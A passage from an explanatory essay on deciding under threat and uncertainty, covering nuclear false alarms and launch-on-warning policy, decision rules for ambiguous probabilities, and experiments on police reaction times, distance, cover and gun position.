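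The conference calls resemble a sequential test, because the officers move to the next stage only if the evidence still points to an attack. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted 78 first-stage conferences on possible threats to North America in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980. Four incidents in that period went to the second stage, and none reached the third, which brings in the president.

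Those counts show how strict the upper limit has to be. If each of the 147 conferences had been a separate test with a 1% false-alarm rate, the United States could have expected one or two mistaken decisions to launch in eighteen months. At 0.01% it could have expected about one per century, which is still hard to accept.

One second-stage conference, in March 1980, quickly settled whether a missile threatened North America. Officers convened it when the possible path of a Soviet missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. They closed it five minutes later, once they knew that the missiles' impact points were in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Union, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, by the White House military assistant William Odom (1980). An earlier alarm, in October 1979, had seemed to show a submarine's missile off the coast of Oregon, but the radar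 had picked up a falling rocket body. Odom told his superior that the alarm made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. Screens at the bomber command's headquarters and the Pentagon showed the same. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president wasn't on board. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* blames a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says that software simulating an attack passed into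 the live display during a computer test, in a way NORAD could not reproduce.

Either way, the command posts were all looking at one source, so their agreement added no evidence. The useful evidence came from radar sites, which reported no missiles, and from satellite data, which failed to confirm the attack six minutes after the alarm. The American system uses both heat-sensing satellites and radars because something that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. Analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas had judged the chance of matching false alarms from two such systems "infinitesimal". They may have been right about the sensors, but the 1979 error entered at a later stage, where a computer combined the sensor data into a single picture.

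A faulty chip caused another alarm in June 1980 by randomly replacing zeros with twos in messages about the number of missiles. Hart and Goldwater explain that the command posts soon distrusted the messages because different posts received different numbers and the sensors reporting directly to them showed nothing. Bomber crews had nevertheless started their engines. Afterwards the bomber command told its duty officers that under most conditions they should compare NORAD's messages with the data from those sensors before alerting the crews.

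Starting a bomber's engines is a holding action, since the crew can shut them down again. Hart and Goldwater thought it prudent, but the other side may see it and prepare in turn. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When reporters asked whether American alerts could set off a chain reaction through Soviet warning systems, a US defence official would not rule it out.

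The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came at a worse time, three weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner. A satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had orders to pass such warnings up the chain of command, but he judged this one false. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the newly installed system. Ground radars also showed no missiles over the following minutes, according to RFE/RL. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the false alarm.

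Petrov was right to give little weight to the four later reported launches, which came from the same system under the same conditions as the first. His argument from the number of missiles was weaker because it depended on his assumptions about how the United States would attack. A small strike aimed at Soviet leaders might have looked similar. He had to decide before he could be certain, since confirmation came only after 23 minutes, by which time real warheads could have landed.

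These cases don't show that trained people will always catch the mistake. The 1979 alarm did not coincide with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis, but the political scientist Scott Sagan worried that it could have, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. In a crisis, the officers would already have thought an attack more likely, so the same false evidence would have brought them closer to a launch.

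### Removing the deadline

Launch on warning saves the defender's silo missiles from destruction and may hit weapons the attacker has kept back, but it can't stop missiles already in flight. The deadline therefore exists mainly because the silos are vulnerable. Submarines hidden at sea can fire hours later, so a country with enough of them can retaliate after the attack, when it knows the attack was real.

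With such a force, the harm of waiting (D in the earlier notation) is roughly the loss of the silo missiles, rather than the loss of all ability to retaliate. The harm of a false alarm, H, is a nuclear war begun by mistake. Someone who thinks H is a hundred times as bad as D should launch on warning only if p, the probability that the attack is real, is above 100/101, or about 99%. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, told Knight-Boyle that warning can give very high confidence but almost never certainty.

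Supporters of launch on warning object that this calculation treats the chance of an attack as fixed, whereas they think the policy lowers it. Harold Brown, later Carter's secretary of defence, argued in 1970 that the possibility of a prompt launch would make an attack on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive" to the Soviet Union. The National Security Archive (2019) collects this and other declassified arguments. A 1975 RAND report also favoured building the capability, so that no enemy could count on destroying the missiles on the ground, but opposed declaring the policy openly.

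Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation at arms talks in 1970, opposed launch on warning. He accepted that Soviet uncertainty about American plans might deter an attack, but thought a mistaken Soviet view of those plans would bring more danger than benefit. Paul Nitze, another delegate, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. Odom criticized the military case for it in 1979, writing that the warning systems were not good enough and that missiles launched on warning would hit empty Soviet silos. He also feared that their explosions would destroy American warheads arriving in a later strike. A directive under President Reagan was meant to preserve the deterrent by keeping Soviet planners uncertain, without making the United States rely irrevocably on launch on warning.

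The deterrence argument is strongest for a country whose other forces might not survive, and weaker if an attacker already expects retaliation from submarines. A better reason to worry about riding out an attack is that the president and the communications system may be more vulnerable than the submarines. Winnefeld (2019), a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warns in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* that it would be very hard to get an order from a successor if the president were killed before acting.

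Winnefeld proposes a third choice, "decide under attack". The president would order a response from submarines, bombers and any surviving silo missiles, but the forces would hold it for a few hours so that the president could cancel it if no warheads landed. If the president died in a real attack, the response would go ahead. Winnefeld would keep silo missiles and the option of an immediate launch for cases in which the president was certain that the attack was real.

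The plan fails if a false warning leads to an order and the president then can't cancel it. Winnefeld considers this combination extremely unlikely, but that assumes the two failures are independent, and a cyberattack might both create the warning and cut the communications. Even then, the president would have hours to correct the mistake, whereas a launch from silos leaves no time. An article in War on the Rocks also calls for a decide-under-attack posture, and describes launch under attack as a response to the vulnerability of missiles and command posts in the 1970s.

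The United States has remained ready to launch on warning since the Cold War, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Knight-Boyle argues that newer weapons make the warning harder to interpret. Officers can't tell from radar and satellites whether a missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and they may not know a hypersonic glider's target because it can change course after it leaves its rocket. She thinks the rational response would probably be to wait and see where the weapon lands, but doubts that every leader would do so under pressure. Cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons could also cut off the information that makes waiting useful.

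*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines American warning rules from 2011, which the military may since have replaced. For short-range missiles aimed at forces in a region, the rules allow more false reports in return for speed, mainly so that those forces can protect themselves. For an attack on the United States, where a report could lead to a nuclear launch, they allow very little error. In peacetime, an operator on a regional warning crew has to take two separate actions to send a missile report, but the site commander may reduce this to one in a crisis or war.

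## Choosing when the probabilities are unknown

An agent can't calculate expected harm without probabilities, and it may have no good source for them. Nobody has a record of past missile attacks on the United States from which to estimate how often a warning is real. A police officer may have only a radio report from a caller he has never met.

In 1961 the military analyst Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, asked his readers to imagine betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one of two urns, each holding 100 balls. One urn held 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other held red and black balls in an unknown proportion. They would win $100 if they drew the colour they had bet on. Most people did not care which colour they bet on, but for either colour they preferred to draw from the urn with the known mix. No probability of drawing red from the urn with the unknown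 mix fits both preferences, because it would have to be below one half when the bet was on red and above one half when the bet was on black.

A third urn held 30 red balls and 60 that were black or yellow in an unknown mix. People often preferred a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". Yellow pays the same in both bets of each pair, so under the standard theory of L. J. Savage it should not affect the choice. Ellsberg reported that several thoughtful people, including Savage, wanted to keep their preferences even after he had pointed out the conflict with the theory.

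Ellsberg used "ambiguity" for a quality of information that depends on how much there is, how reliable it is, and whether the sources agree. An agent with many conflicting reports may therefore still face a lot of ambiguity. One of his examples was the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent.

### A range instead of a number

The person betting on the third urn knows that the chance of black is between zero and two thirds. An officer can likewise give a range for p, the chance of a real threat.

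Sometimes the officer needs only a range for p. With his earlier figures (H = D = 100, q = 0.3 and a perfect signal), waiting has an expected harm of 30p. Never shooting has an expected harm of 100p, which is higher at any p above zero. Shooting now has an expected harm of 100(1 − p), which is higher at any p below about 0.77. If he is confident that p is no higher than 0.75, he should therefore wait, and a more exact figure wouldn't change his decision.

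He may know as little about q as about p. If p is no higher than one half, he does not need to know q either, because the expected harm of waiting, 100qp, is less than that of both alternatives for every q below 1.

When the signal is fallible, waiting is his best option over a narrower range of p. With q back at 0.3, waiting and then following the earlier signal, which has 10% false alarms and 5% misses, beats both alternatives only if p is between about 0.13 and 0.73.

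### Three rules for choosing over a range

Now suppose the officer can say only that p is between 0.05 and 0.9, and that the signal is perfect again. Waiting no longer wins throughout the range, because at p = 0.9 shooting now has an expected harm of 10 and waiting has one of 27. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases:

- Worst-case expected utility: find each option's highest expected harm anywhere in the range, and choose the option for which this figure is lowest.
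- Minimax regret: at each p, subtract the expected harm of the best option from that of the option in question. The difference is the option's regret. Choose the option whose greatest regret is lowest.
- Dominance: rule out an option if some other option is better at every p in the range. Any option that remains is permissible.

The table applies the first two rules to this range and to a narrower one.

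| | Worst harm, p from 0.05 to 0.9 | Greatest regret | Worst harm, p from 0.7 to 0.9 | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot now | 95 | 93.5 | 30 | 9 |
| Never shoot | 90 | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Wait | 27 | 17 | 27 | 17 |

With the wide range, the officer waits under either rule. With the narrow range, he waits under the worst-case rule but shoots under minimax regret. In both cases, dominance rules out never shooting, because waiting is always better, but it allows him either to shoot or to wait.

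The disagreement over the narrow range shows a weakness in the worst-case rule, which compares the harm of shooting at p = 0.7 with the harm of waiting at p = 0.9, even though p can't have both values. Minimax regret compares the options at the same p. But an option's regret depends on which other options are available, so adding an option that nobody would choose can reverse the ranking of the others.

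The worst-case rule has a well-developed foundation. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) proved in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* that agents follow it if their preferences satisfy a short list of conditions. Most of the conditions are standard, but two replace the usual requirement that mixing two options with the same third option never changes their order. The first keeps this requirement only when the third option has a certain outcome. The second requires that an agent who is indifferent between two options like a mixture of them at least as well as either one. In Ellsberg's unknown urn, tossing a coin to decide between a bet on red and a bet on black gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn holds, so a cautious person might prefer the coin toss to either bet.

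The rule also accounts for the choices that troubled Savage. With the third urn, the worst expected winnings in the first choice are about $33 for red and nothing for black. In the second, they are about $33 for "red or yellow" and $67 for "black or yellow". Ellsberg pointed out that minimax regret, which Savage had suggested in 1954, can't explain people's preferences because it makes each pair a tie.

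Dominance requires much less. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* traces it to the economist Truman Bewley and pairs it with the worst-case rule. A preference is objectively rational if it holds at every probability in the set, and the worst-case rule supplies a subjectively rational choice where the objective test gives no answer. Likewise, the officer can defend waiting to anyone who accepts his estimates of the harms and agrees that p is below 0.77. If p might be higher, his choice also depends on how cautious he is.

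### When learning widens the range

Good's result that free information cannot hurt assumes that the agent has a single probability for each event. If the agent has a range of probabilities instead, an observation can leave the agent less certain no matter what is observed. Statisticians call this dilation, and Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) note in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that it conflicts with Good's result.

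*When Ignorance is Bliss* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) describes a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis. She knows that one third of such patients have tuberculosis, and that the wrong treatment does 100 units of harm and the right one does none. Treating for flu has an expected harm of 33, so she plans to do that. She then learns that the patient lives in the east of the city. She knows tuberculosis may be more common in some districts, but has no idea which ones or by how much.

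If everyone with tuberculosis lives in the east and everyone with flu lives in the west, this patient certainly has tuberculosis. If the reverse is true, the patient certainly has flu. Every probability in between is also possible, so her estimate has widened from exactly one third to the whole range from 0 to 1. An address in the west would have had the same effect.

Each treatment now has a worst-case expected harm of 100, so her best choice under the worst-case rule is to toss a coin between them, which has an expected harm of 50. She has abandoned a plan she knew had an expected harm of 33, and she would have done so whatever the address was. If she had foreseen this, she would have refused to look at the address even though looking was free. Minimax regret also leads her to toss the coin. Dominance allows her to stick to the plan but no longer gives her a reason to.

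Grünwald and Halpern conclude that she should ignore the address. Treating for flu has an expected harm of 33 however address and disease are connected, and Grünwald and Halpern prove that no other plan has a lower worst-case expected harm. The proof assumes that she knows nothing about the connection, so it doesn't justify ignoring an address in a district with a known outbreak.

Their paper *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) explains the reversal by imagining an opponent who picks the least favourable probabilities from the set. When the doctor makes her plan, she guards against an opponent who must pick before anyone sees the address. After reading it, she guards against one who picks knowing the address. Different plans are best against different opponents, so the reversal isn't a contradiction. The explanation also suggests that she has good reason to keep to her original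 plan, because the patient was already ill when she read the address and nobody chose the disease in response to it. An officer can be less sure about keeping to his plan, because the man in front of him may see what the officer sees and then decide what to do.

Another reply is to restrict the sets of probabilities that an agent may use. If a set is "rectangular", meaning that it contains every combination of the possible chances of each observation with the possible probabilities after it, the worst-case rule leads to the same choice before and after the observation. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) shows how to enlarge any set until it has this property, but warns that the agent may then perceive more ambiguity. This is a serious drawback for the doctor, because her enlarged set would allow any probability of tuberculosis from the start. She would have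 to discard the one figure she knew and toss the coin straight away.

Dilation also depends on how the agent revises its probabilities. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) shows that one updating rule can produce dilation when another rule, applied to the same set of probabilities, does not. Choosing a rule means making an assumption about how the evidence reached the agent, so switching rules to avoid dilation is legitimate only if the new rule's assumption is true.

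Some defenders of imprecise probabilities see no problem with the doctor's wide range, because she really doesn't know what an eastern address means. The range does seem to describe what she knows about patients in the east, but it doesn't oblige her to base her choice on its worst end.

An agent waiting under threat should therefore ask what information it is waiting for. If a clear view of the man's hands settles whether he is a threat, it can't widen the officer's range of probabilities. Seeing a tattoo might widen it if the officer has no idea whether armed men are more likely to have one. Waiting for that sort of detail exposes the officer to attack and may leave him less certain than before. He can guard against this by deciding beforehand which observations will count, as he would in setting a stopping rule.

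### Which payoff is ambiguous

Economists have used the worst-case rule to study irreversible investments, and they have found that ambiguity can make the wait longer or shorter.

In *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, Nishimura and Ozaki (2002) describe a firm that owns a patent and can build a factory this year or next. Suppose the factory costs 100 and, if built now, earns 30 this year. Next year it earns 150 in a boom or 50 in a slump. Ignore interest. A firm that waits will build only in a boom. If the chance of a boom is one half, building now is worth 30 and waiting is worth 25, so the firm builds. If the firm knows only that the chance is between 0.3 and 0.7, and judges each option by its worst case, a 0.3 chance, building now is worth 10 and waiting is worth 15. The firm then waits, because waiting lets it avoid building in a slump. Ambiguity has delayed the investment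 and halved the value of the patent, from 30 to 15.

In an example from Miao and Wang's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (2004), ambiguity has the opposite effect and shortens the delay. An investor can pay 145 for a project that is worth 100 today and will rise or fall by half in each of the next two periods. The investor values a payoff one period away at only a fifth of its size. Suppose the project has risen once, to 150. Buying now earns 5, and buying after another rise would earn 80. If another rise has an even chance, waiting is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 80 = 8, so the investor waits. If the chance might be as low as one quarter, waiting is worth only 4 in the worst case, so the investor buys now.

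The difference lies in what the investor knows after acting. Miao and Wang's investor receives a project of known value at purchase, so ambiguity reduces only the value of waiting. The patent holder's profits remain ambiguous after the factory is built, and in that example ambiguity reduces the value of building more than the value of waiting. Miao and Wang show that ambiguity always makes the investor act sooner if acting settles the payoff, but can lead to acting sooner or later if it doesn't. For example, ambiguity about future profits makes a firm close sooner, while ambiguity about what it could earn elsewhere makes it stay open longer.

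For the officer, this means doubt about q counts only against waiting. At p = 0.6, shooting now has an expected harm of 40, and waiting has an expected harm of 18 if q is 0.3. If q might be as high as 0.8, the expected harm of waiting could be 48, so he should shoot under the worst-case rule. A software agent considering whether to delete an old table usually knows roughly what keeping it costs but not how much harm losing it would do, so doubt counts against deletion instead.

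### Precautionary rules

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for serious or irreversible harm of unknown probability. Under the best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against such harm to the environment. Stronger versions forbid an act that might cause irreversible harm until someone has shown that it is safe.

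The worst-case rule supports the stronger version for the software agent. With the earlier figures, deleting a table that someone needs does 100 units of harm and keeping a useless one does 5, so an agent that knows nothing about the user's wishes should keep the table. This conclusion depends only on the sizes of the two harms, so irreversibility matters only because it makes the first harm so large.

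The same reasoning can lead an officer to shoot. If he knows nothing about p, his range is 0 to 1. The worst expected harm is H if he shoots and qD if he waits for a perfect signal. With the usual figures, these are 100 and 30, so he waits. But if he considers a missed attack four times as bad as shooting a harmless man, D is 400 and the worst expected harms become 100 and 120. Under the worst-case rule, he should then shoot, even though he knows nothing about the man. Minimax regret gives the same result. Shooting guards against one irreversible harm by risking another, and a rule that forbids irreversible harm doesn't determine which he should risk.

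He turned to the worst-case rule because he didn't know p, but his answer may also depend on the highest p he will consider, which he can't defend. If D is 400 and the lowest p he will consider is 0.05, raising the highest from 0.75 to 0.85 changes the answer from waiting to shooting.

The Rio version is weaker, since it rules out only doubt by itself as an excuse for delay. In environmental policy it often favours acting early, whereas for the officer and the software agent, caution means postponing the irreversible act. None of the three rules bans irreversible acts in general, but they support waiting if useful evidence is coming and the harm expected during the delay is small compared with the harm of a false alarm. One of the clearest cases is an officer who is sure that p is below 0.77 and will soon see the man's hands. Waiting is better at every probability he takes seriously, so he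 can prefer it without any special aversion to ambiguity.

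## Gaining time through distance, cover and weapon position

An officer who decides to wait can often lower q, the chance that a real attacker strikes before the officer knows enough to respond. Some tactics, such as getting behind a parked car or backing away from a man with a knife, gain time and also reduce the officer's risk. Holding the gun lower delays any shot by a fraction of a second. The most dangerous way to gain time is to stand close to the man, in the open, and hold fire until he moves.

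### The reaction gap

An attacker who has decided to shoot only has to carry out the decision. The officer has to notice the movement, work out what it means, choose a response and carry it out. This disadvantage is called the reaction gap, and moving faster doesn't eliminate it. In one lab experiment, volunteers raced in pairs to push a row of buttons. The one who reacted moved 21 milliseconds faster than the one who went first, but took more than 200 milliseconds to begin. Officers in Tempe, Arizona, who had to pull a trigger when a light came on took 0.31 seconds, of which 0.23 passed before the finger moved. When they had to interpret several rows of lights, they took 0.56 seconds. In the second test, 9% of officers shot when they should not have and 4% failed to shoot when they should have.

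Blair and colleagues, who review those experiments, measured the gap in 2011 with 24 officers, most of them from tactical units. Each officer stood ten feet from a student who held a training pistol loaded with wax bullets, either down at the side or against the student's own head. The officer already had his gun aimed and ordered the student to drop the weapon. The researchers had told four in five students to shoot at some point after the first command and the rest to surrender. They then timed 159 exchanges of fire from video, frame by frame.

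On average, the students fired 0.38 seconds after their gun hand began to move, and the officers fired 0.39 seconds after that movement began. The officers fired first in 39% of exchanges, the students fired first in 49%, and 12% were ties. When an officer fired first, his lead was under 0.2 seconds, so most of the students he beat would still have fired. The students hit the officers in half of the exchanges. Students holding the gun to their own head fired about as quickly as those holding it at their side.

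Officers on patrol would probably be slower. *Assessing between-officer variability*, a 2024 paper in the journal *Ergonomics*, tested 42 officers in a live-acted scenario in which a man eventually fired. According to Police1, 36% of the officers did not draw until after he had fired, and the 81% who shot back took almost two seconds on average. That time starts at the man's shot, whereas Blair and colleagues timed from the suspect's first movement, so these officers were even further behind than the figures show.

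Blair and colleagues concluded that it is unreasonable to expect an officer in this position to wait for the suspect to raise the gun. Even highly trained officers in nearly ideal conditions can't count on firing first, so an officer who waits may be shot. They thought an officer at that distance and with no cover could lawfully shoot a man who had ignored repeated orders to drop his gun. But they rejected the conclusion that officers should "shoot everyone with a gun".

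The experiment measured how dangerous it is to wait when the suspect is going to shoot. The decision also depends on how many people who keep hold of a gun are going to shoot, which the experiment could not measure. The students hit the officers in half of the exchanges, so q is about 0.5. If a false alarm and a successful attack are equally bad, and the suspect's next movement shows what he intends, waiting is better than shooting at once whenever p is below two thirds. In the experiment p was 80%, so shooting at once would have been the better policy, but only because the researchers had told four students in five to attack. If an attack is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to one third.

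Waiting also had a benefit in the experiment. In 48 of the 240 encounters, the students had been told to surrender, and the officers did not shoot any of them.

The experiment also excluded the best alternatives to shooting, because tape on the floor kept the officer and the student in place and neither had anything to hide behind. Blair and colleagues accept this point and advise police to avoid facing an armed suspect without distance or cover. They say that decisions early in an encounter matter as much as the final choice to shoot. Their results support shooting early only for an officer who is already trapped in the open at close range.

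### The 21-foot rule

Distance gives an officer time against an attacker with a knife, because the attacker has to cross it. In the early 1980s Dennis Tueller, a police sergeant in Salt Lake City, ran a drill in which one officer charged with a mock knife from about 21 feet and another tried to draw and fire first. The charge and the draw each took about 1.5 seconds. Tueller called 21 feet a "danger zone", within which an officer might not be able to defend himself. Some police agencies instead taught 21 feet as a safe distance. A popular training video told officers that 21 feet gave them time to draw, fire two aimed shots and move out of the way.

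Sandel, Martaindale and Blair (2020), in *A scientific examination of the 21-foot rule*, tested the two halves of the drill separately. They had 76 students run 21 feet between laser gates, which took 1.5 seconds on average. Then 57 officers with holstered pistols interviewed an actor who, after a few minutes of conversation, pulled out a training knife that gave electric shocks and charged. Seven officers failed to draw their pistols. The other 50 took an average of 1.43 seconds to draw and fire, and 12 of them missed.

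An attacker covers about a foot in the officer's average lead of 0.07 seconds, so an outstretched arm can eliminate that lead. Sandel and colleagues calculated that 95% of the officers who drew successfully would fire before the attacker reached them if the gap were about 32 feet. At the students' average speed, the extra 11 feet gives an officer roughly 0.8 seconds. Even 32 feet may not be enough, because the calculation leaves out officers who fumble the draw, and a person with a knife may keep running after being shot.

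An officer with a holstered gun therefore can't safely wait for someone with a knife to charge from much closer than 32 feet unless the officer moves or something slows the attacker down. This doesn't mean that an officer should shoot anyone who comes within that distance with a knife.

Sandel and colleagues also tested movement. In their last experiment, 137 students tried to touch an experienced officer with a chalk knife while he drew and fired a blank.

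| What the officer did | Charges in which the knife touched him |
|---|---|
| Stood still | 33% |
| Moved forward at 45 degrees | 25.6% |
| Backed away | 7.7% |
| Sidestepped | 5.3% |

The last two percentages represent three touches and two touches, so the experiment can't show which of those movements is safer. Trainers often discourage backing away because an officer can't see what is behind him and may fall. The students also stopped running when they heard the blank, which a real attacker might not do. One officer did all the drawing, so the results may depend on his skill.

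If a man has a gun, an officer who steps back gains no time to react, because a bullet crosses 32 feet almost instantly. The added distance makes the shot more likely to miss, but it may also make it harder for the officer to see what the man is holding, so the information he is waiting for becomes less reliable.

### Where the officer points the gun

In September 2016 an officer in El Cajon, California, aimed a pistol at Alfred Olango while ordering him to take his hand out of his pocket. Olango suddenly pulled out a vaping device and pointed it with both hands, and the officer shot him dead. Paul Taylor, whose experiment on radio reports came up earlier, begins *"Engineering Resilience" Into Split-Second Shoot/No Shoot Decisions* (2021) with this case and asks whether officers would make fewer such mistakes if they held the gun lower.

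Taylor randomly assigned 313 serving officers to one of three positions in front of a simulator screen. All of them heard the same call about a stranger near an empty house who appeared to be holding a gun. A man then appeared on the screen, ten feet away, with his hands in his jacket pockets. Six seconds later he whipped out either a gun or a phone and pointed it at the officer. American Cop, a magazine for police officers, gives the results for each position:

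| Position of the gun | Shot the man with the phone | Average time to shoot the man with the gun |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed, looking through the sights | 64% | 0.51 seconds |
| Lowered to the bottom of the breastbone | 57% | 0.55 seconds |
| Lowered to the navel | 30% | 0.62 seconds |

Holding the gun at the navel instead of aiming it cut wrong shots by more than half and delayed firing by 0.11 seconds. Every officer who faced a gun fired, even from the low position. Firing from this position is also much faster than drawing from the holster first, judging by the 1.43 seconds that officers took to draw and fire in the knife experiment.

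Taylor isn't sure why the low position helps. In an article by Charles Remsberg for the police training company Calibre Press, he suggests that raised arms and a raised gun may block the officer's view of the man's hands, so the officer has to judge by the movement of the man's shoulders. Raising the gun may also take just long enough for the officer to recognise a phone and stop. Taylor told KUNM, a public radio station in New Mexico, that the low position cancelled out the extra wrong shots that a false report of a gun tends to cause. But the simulator had none of the distractions of a real call, and he advises police departments against making rules about gun position until researchers know more.

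### Is a tenth of a second worth it?

Taylor's experiment had no real opponent who could fire first, so it does not show how much the 0.11-second delay would reduce an officer's chance of firing first. Blair and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate. Suspects fired an average of 0.01 seconds before officers, and the difference between their times had a standard deviation of 0.11 seconds. If these differences follow a normal distribution, an officer with an aimed gun fires first about 46% of the time. This fits the results well, since officers won 39% of exchanges outright and tied another 12%. Adding 0.11 seconds to the officer's time increases the suspect's average lead to 0.12 seconds and cuts the officer's chance of firing first to about 14%.

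So the low position prevents 34 wrong shots in every 100 encounters with a harmless man, and loses about 33 more races in every 100 encounters with an attacker. If L is the harm of losing a race and H, as before, is the harm of a false alarm, the low position is better when:

(1 − p) × 0.34 × H > p × 0.33 × L

If L and H are equal, this holds while p is below about one half. The table shows the expected number of wrong shots and lost races per 100 encounters.

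| p | Gun aimed | Gun at the navel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 wrong shots + 11 lost races = 62 | 24 + 17 = 41 |
| 0.5 | 32 + 27 = 59 | 15 + 43 = 58 |
| 0.8 | 13 + 43 = 56 | 6 + 69 = 75 |

Winning or losing the race doesn't fully determine whether someone is hit. The low position is better up to a p of about two thirds if a lost race is half as bad as a wrong shooting, and up to about one fifth if it is four times as bad.

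The calculation is only illustrative because it combines two different experiments. Blair's suspects already had a gun in hand, but Taylor's man had to pull one from a pocket, which may take longer and make the officer's 0.11 seconds matter less. The table also can't be used to decide whether to shoot. It doesn't count the benefit of stopping an attacker who has fired first, so on these figures an officer who never fired would do better than either of the others at any p below about 0.58. The table does suggest that an officer who thinks the man is probably harmless should not aim at him while waiting to see his hands.

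### Learning where to look

Training can also help officers look more quickly and accurately, without adding delay during an encounter. People see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, in an area about as wide as a thumb at arm's length. Just outside it, visual detail falls by half, and the brain fills in the rest partly from what the person expects. An officer who watches a man's face after a radio report of a gun may therefore mistakenly see a gun in the man's hand.

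In an experiment by Vickers and Lewinski, experienced tactical officers looked at a man's hands before the object in them was visible, while new officers more often looked at his face or surroundings. When he was holding a phone, the experienced officers shot 18% of the time and the new officers 62%.

In *Improving the Accuracy of Firearm Identification in a Dynamic Use of Force*, Martaindale (2021) tried to teach this habit in about 20 minutes. The participants were 87 criminal justice students, not police officers. One group practised telling guns from objects such as wallets and hairbrushes, first in plain photographs, then on a person's body and finally in videos of people turning round or reaching into a pocket. They found out after each answer whether they were right, but got no instruction on where to look. The other group did the same exercise with vowels and consonants.

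The next day, after another round of practice, both groups watched ten scenes from a police simulator and called out if they saw a gun. The group that had practised with guns made 22 errors, and the other group made 61. Those who had practised with guns also fixed their eyes on the object sooner, after 0.39 seconds instead of 0.46. They may have called out slightly faster when they saw a gun, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

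In the earlier officer's calculation, this kind of training improves the signal without lengthening the wait. But calling out "gun" is easier than deciding whether to shoot, and a test the next day gives little evidence of how long the benefit lasts. *Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios* (Olma, Sutter and Sülzenbrück, 2024) provides some evidence on decisions to shoot. The study randomly assigned 52 second-year police cadets to training in attention and gaze or to more traditional training, and found that the attention and gaze training improved their decisions.

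### Which tactics to try first

An officer who has a choice should start with cover, since it can protect him for as long as he stays behind it. Suppose cover lowers the chance that an attacker hits him during the wait from one half, as in the experiment by Blair and colleagues, to one in ten. If the harms are equal, he should then wait for a clear signal at any p below about 91%, instead of about 67%. Cover only has this effect if it stops bullets, and a hedge or a thin wall may only hide him.

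Blair and colleagues cite a review of 271 police shootings in Philadelphia in which at most about a quarter of the officers had used cover. Cover can also fail. They describe a sergeant in Conroe, Texas, who took cover behind his car door in April 2011 and repeatedly ordered a man to put down a shotgun. The man shot the sergeant, who lost an eye. A car door leaves part of the body exposed, and an officer who has to see a suspect's hands usually has to expose his head.

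Distance is the next option after cover. It protects the officer less than good cover does and may make a suspect's hands harder to see, but it is often available when cover is not. Even in a small space, an officer can keep a table or a parked car between himself and someone with a knife. Sandel and colleagues also mention having suspects face away with their hands on their heads, which gives the officer more time to react but works only if the suspects comply. Sidestepping is for use once an attack has begun.

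If the officer has to stay where he is, lowering the gun is the next best way to gain time, provided he thinks the man is more likely to be harmless than not. Holding fire in the open at close range comes last, because the officer then bears all the danger of waiting, but it may still be right if p is low.

This ranking is based only on the officer's own risk. If he backs away from an armed man, the man may end up closer to bystanders than to the police, so the tactic that is safest for the officer can be the most dangerous for someone else.

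### The shooting of Tamir Rice

On 22 November 2014 a caller told the Cleveland police that someone in a park was pointing a pistol at people. He added that the person was "probably a juvenile" and the gun "probably fake", but the dispatcher passed on neither remark. Tamir Rice was 12 years old and had a toy that looked almost exactly like a real pistol. Officer Frank Garmback drove across the grass towards him with a trainee, Timothy Loehmann, in the passenger seat. Loehmann shot Rice less than two seconds after opening the car door, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Closing of Investigation into 2014 Officer Involved Shooting*. Rice died the next morning.

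Loehmann was between four and a half and seven feet away when he fired, closer than the officers in any of these experiments. In *Preliminary Expert Report of Jeffrey J. Noble* (2015), Noble, a former deputy police chief whom Rice's family hired as an expert, argues that the officers had given up the chance to take more time before Loehmann got out of the car. He writes that the trees were bare and the officers had a clear view of the picnic shelter where Rice was sitting alone. They could have stopped before entering the park, called to him from behind the car doors and waited for other officers. From there they could have watched what he did with the gun, and because it was a toy, he would have been no danger to them however long they took.

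Garmback had not meant to stop so close. The car slid about 40 feet on the wet ground, according to the Department of Justice. But the plan left no margin for a skid, and even without one, it involved driving up to someone the officers believed to be armed.

The officers had reason to hurry because they believed a grown man was pointing a real gun at people on a playground, and a slow approach might have left children in danger. That reason became much weaker once they could see the shelter, since nobody else was near Rice.

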